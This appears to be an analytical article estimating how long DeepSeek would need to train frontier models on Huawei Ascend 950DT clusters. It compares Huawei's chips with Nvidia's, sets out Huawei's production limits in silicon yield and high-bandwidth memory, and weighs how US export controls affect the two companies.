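By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported that DeepSeek had received a training cluster of 950DTs or started a large training run on one. The only 950DT system DeepSeek is known to use has 128 chips and serves V4.1 Flash.

But Huawei is shipping the chip. The first cluster of 950DTs went into service in mid-November in a city on China's southern coast, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei and several other Chinese companies built it for foreign customers at a cost of 1 billion yuan (about $150 million). The research institute Epoch AI assumes each 950DT costs around $20,000. At that price the cluster has at most 7,500 chips, and probably far fewer, since the money also paid for networks and other equipment.

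If this really was the first 950DT cluster in China, DeepSeek is very unlikely to have had thousands of the chips running before then. Starting training by the end of the year, as EconoTimes reported, would most likely mean small test runs.

### How long would V4-Pro take to train?

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token includes two for the multiplication and addition that each parameter requires when the model makes its prediction. The other four come from working backwards through the model to calculate the corrections, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro:

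6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Ten thousand 950DTs have a combined peak of 10¹⁹ operations per second in FP8. Training would take them 56 days at 20% utilisation and 32 days at 35%. Huawei's utilisation figures for clusters of 100,000 chips are 20% without its new interconnect and 35% with it. A smaller cluster usually loses less time to communication, so 35% is plausible for 10,000 chips. The engineers in Shenzhen reached 34% on older chips.

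The table shows the results of the same method for other cases. The figure for Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, is Cunningham's estimate, which assumes 35 trillion tokens because Moonshot has not disclosed the number. In 2023, the US government required labs to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

| Training run | Operations | 950DT chips | Days at 20% | Days at 35% |
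|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 10,000 | 56 | 32 |
| V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 16,000 | 35 | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 139 | 79 |
| A run at the US reporting level | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 58 | 33 |

DeepSeek has not announced V5's size. If V5 has twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro and trains on twice as many tokens, it will need four times the arithmetic.

Huawei expects training clusters much larger than the 16,000 chips Liang mentioned. Wang said in September that 100,000 chips would soon be the standard configuration for training a leading model, 李 reported.

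#### What the estimate leaves out

The formula includes only multiplications by the model's parameters. It leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention. That work grows with the length of the text, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on texts of up to a million tokens.

The peak rate is also too high because it applies to FP8, and DeepSeek does some of its arithmetic in 16 bits, which the 950 does about half as fast. Shan and Patel wrote that only a fraction of the 950's dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, and that Huawei sells the rest in weaker versions. If the 950DTs in a cluster had only 28 of their 36 matrix cores in use, as some 950PRs do, the estimate would rise from 56 days to about 70.

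Breakdowns make training take longer, and instability in the model can too. While training V4, DeepSeek repeatedly saw loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only until the spikes came back. The engineers found they could prevent spikes by having the router use slightly older parameters to choose experts. This slows training by about 20% while it is switched on, so they used it only after a spike. On unfamiliar chips, they would also have to work out whether a spike came from the model or from faulty hardware.

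Cunningham allowed for breakdowns and was more pessimistic. He estimated that 50,000 950DTs would take 49 days to train a model like Kimi K3, with a range of 33 to 146 days. That means each chip would average only about 11% of its FP8 peak over the run. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would need about 99 days for V4-Pro, with a range of roughly 67 to 295 days.

These figures leave out the many smaller models a lab first trains to test designs and data, as well as the post-training of the finished model. Cunningham put the main run at a fifth or less of the computing a new model requires. On that basis, developing a model like V4-Pro entirely on 10,000 950DTs would take at least 160 to 280 days, even at Huawei's utilisation rates. DeepSeek could shorten this by running the experiments on its Nvidia chips and keeping the Ascend cluster for the main run.

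### Has anyone done this on Chinese chips?

Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, said in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them per token. Training it on more than 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than training V4-Pro did.

Meituan did not name the chip but said that each one had less memory than the 80 GB on Nvidia's H800, and that memory was the main bottleneck. The smaller memory rules out the 910C and the 950, as Cunningham pointed out, and suggests either Huawei's older 910B, with 64 GB, or a similar chip from another maker. Cunningham estimated that the final run took about 33 days.

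The company also says the run finished without rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, but it hasn't published the running time, utilisation or failure rate. If its account is accurate, Chinese chips older than the 950 have already completed a pre-training run of the size DeepSeek needs. That makes the R2 failure of 2025 a weaker reason to doubt V5.

LongCat is less capable than the leading models, but this is weak evidence against the chips, because a model's quality also depends on its data, its design and the skill of the lab. Any chip that does the arithmetic correctly will produce much the same model, though it may take longer.

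### Where does the sevenfold gap with Nvidia come from?

Reports that Nvidia's best chip is seven times as powerful as Huawei's are based on a comparison of peak FP4 performance. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's B300, at 13.5 PFLOPS, with Huawei's Ascend 950, at 2 PFLOPS, a ratio of 6.75.

FP8 speed is a better guide than FP4 speed to how well the chips would train DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek trains mostly in FP8 and V4's FP4 parameters don't make the arithmetic any faster on current chips. When Cunningham compared the 950DT with Nvidia's GB300 in equivalent formats, he found the GB300 was about five times as fast. In FP8, the 950DT is roughly half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

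The gap in real training is probably wider than either figure. In Cunningham's model, a GB300 has eight to ten times the training output of a 950DT, because Huawei's clusters lose more time to communication and failures. For inference, where memory bandwidth matters more, the GB300 has only about three times the output.

Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. That ratio is reasonable for inference, but for training the Huawei chips would match only about 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

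*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent had at least 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, which are older Nvidia chips. DeepSeek would need about 40,000 950DTs to match the peak FP8 rate of those 20,000 chips.

Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, would have just under nine times the FP4 performance of Huawei's 960DT, which is due in the first quarter of 2027 (35 PFLOPS against 4). Epoch AI expected a gap of 17.5 times that year because it compared Rubin with the 950, which has 2 PFLOPS. It was using Huawei's old schedule, in which the 960 arrived at the end of 2027.

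The gap between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's 950DT narrows further when price is taken into account. Epoch AI put the B300 at about $40,000, so a dollar spent on it would buy about 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic as a dollar spent on the 950DT, and the same amount of memory bandwidth. Both prices are guesses, and a Chinese lab that has to smuggle its B300s would presumably pay more.

### What limits Huawei's output?

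DeepSeek's advice can help Huawei use its silicon and memory better, but it can't get Huawei more of either or better machines for making them.

#### Factories and yield

SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on silicon. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will use for Rubin. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference to last until at least 2030.

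Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but these are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the dies a factory makes for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres are usable. At the same defect density, only 12% of dies of 800 square millimetres would be usable. The same formula gives 18% for dies of 665 square millimetres, the size of the two in each 910C, and 35% for dies of 400 square millimetres, roughly the size Huawei chose for the 950. The true yields are not public, and Huawei can sell some faulty dies with a few cores switched off. Still, the example shows why Huawei would make the 950's dies smaller than the 910C's, even though this left less room for arithmetic units.

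The 960 uses the same process as the 950, according to Epoch AI, and the 970 will probably gain only about 20% in density. Huawei therefore has to use about twice as much silicon to double a chip's speed. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but doesn't expect to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030.

#### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before the US restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of that stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese makers, chiefly CXMT, which are only starting to mass-produce this kind of memory.

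Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It expects half to be 950PRs, which use a slower kind of memory, and 430,000 to be 910Cs. Only about 320,000 would be 950DTs, and a quarter of those would depend on smuggled memory. These are rough estimates, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative.

By this count, a training cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 3% of a year's supply of 950DTs, which Huawei could easily spare for such an important customer. The 160,000 chips for Ulanqab would take half of the year's supply. DeepSeek is therefore much more likely to run short of chips to serve its users, or for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, than to train another V4-Pro.

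The 960DT won't relieve the memory shortage. It has twice the 950DT's FP8 rate but also up to twice its memory, so a given supply of memory is enough for half as many chips, with the same total computing power. DeepSeek would benefit from having fewer chips to connect and keep running.

Design advice could matter here. If DeepSeek could train its models with less memory per chip, it could ask Huawei for a version with less, and Huawei could make more of them. However, the Shenzhen engineers lost much of their training time to communication between chips, partly because the chips had too little memory. Making more chips would also require more silicon from SMIC, which might then become the bottleneck.

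#### Total output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 production will equal 880,000 H100s in computing power and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, that figure would stay around 1% until 2028. If it also had ten times as much smuggled memory as Chinese makers could supply, the figure would still reach only about 11% in 2028.

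DeepSeek also has to share this output with Huawei's other customers. American labs share Nvidia's output too, but they also buy chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Under these conditions DeepSeek can continue training strong models, particularly if it keeps finding ways to train them with less computation, but it can't match the number of chips used in the largest American training runs.

The collaboration can help most with this by raising utilisation. Going from 20% to 35% gives DeepSeek as much training as buying 75% more chips would, without using more memory or silicon. Much of that improvement comes from software and the links between chips, which the two companies can still change after a chip's design is finished.

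### Do export controls help or hurt Huawei?

Critics argue that the US controls pushed DeepSeek and Huawei together. Jensen Huang called DeepSeek running on Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America, The Next Web reported. He reasons that labs that can't buy Nvidia's chips will write software for Chinese ones, which makes it easier to do without CUDA. Huang loses sales because of the controls, so he is not neutral. But DeepSeek's kernels and libraries for Ascend are the kind of software he means, and any Huawei customer can now use them.

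Epoch AI, which thinks the controls hold Huawei back, describes a similar process. Nvidia improves its chips partly because leading labs push them to their limits and expose bottlenecks, and a shortage of Nvidia chips leads Chinese labs to do the same for Huawei. Epoch AI thinks this process is still at an early stage and notes that Chinese labs still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

Supporters of the controls argue that they limit the chips Huawei can make, however well it works with DeepSeek. The restrictions on lithography machines keep its transistors larger, and the restrictions on memory keep its production low. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which argued against loosening the rules, found that Nvidia's H200 had nine times the processing power that the US limits allow and was far better for training than any chip then available in China. A lab that could buy H200s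 freely would immediately gain more training power than it could from years of advising Huawei.

The controls have also worked less well than their designers intended. According to CSIS, the first version, in October 2022, blocked only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links. Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but took until October 2023 to fix it. DeepSeek later trained V3 on H800s, one of the chips Nvidia had adapted this way. Huawei also got around the rules, buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024, according to Epoch AI. CSIS concluded that controls could slow China's efforts but not stop them.

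It is hard to tell how much of the collaboration US export controls caused. Huawei was already developing Ascend and UnifiedBus before the US restricted sales of AI chips to China, and Beijing also pushed for the use of Chinese chips. DeepSeek would probably have worked with Huawei to some extent anyway, but with unrestricted access to Nvidia chips, it would have had much less reason to rewrite its kernels or to plan V5's training around a slower chip.

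Export controls can bring DeepSeek and Huawei closer while reducing the number of chips they have to work with, so both sides can be right about what the controls do. They disagree about which effect matters more. Until about 2028, the controls seem to prevent much more chip production than DeepSeek's help could add. After that the balance is less clear, because Chinese memory production should grow quickly and the software written for Ascend will still exist. Lifting the controls would not necessarily reverse the shift to Huawei's chips, since Beijing could still tell Chinese labs to buy them.
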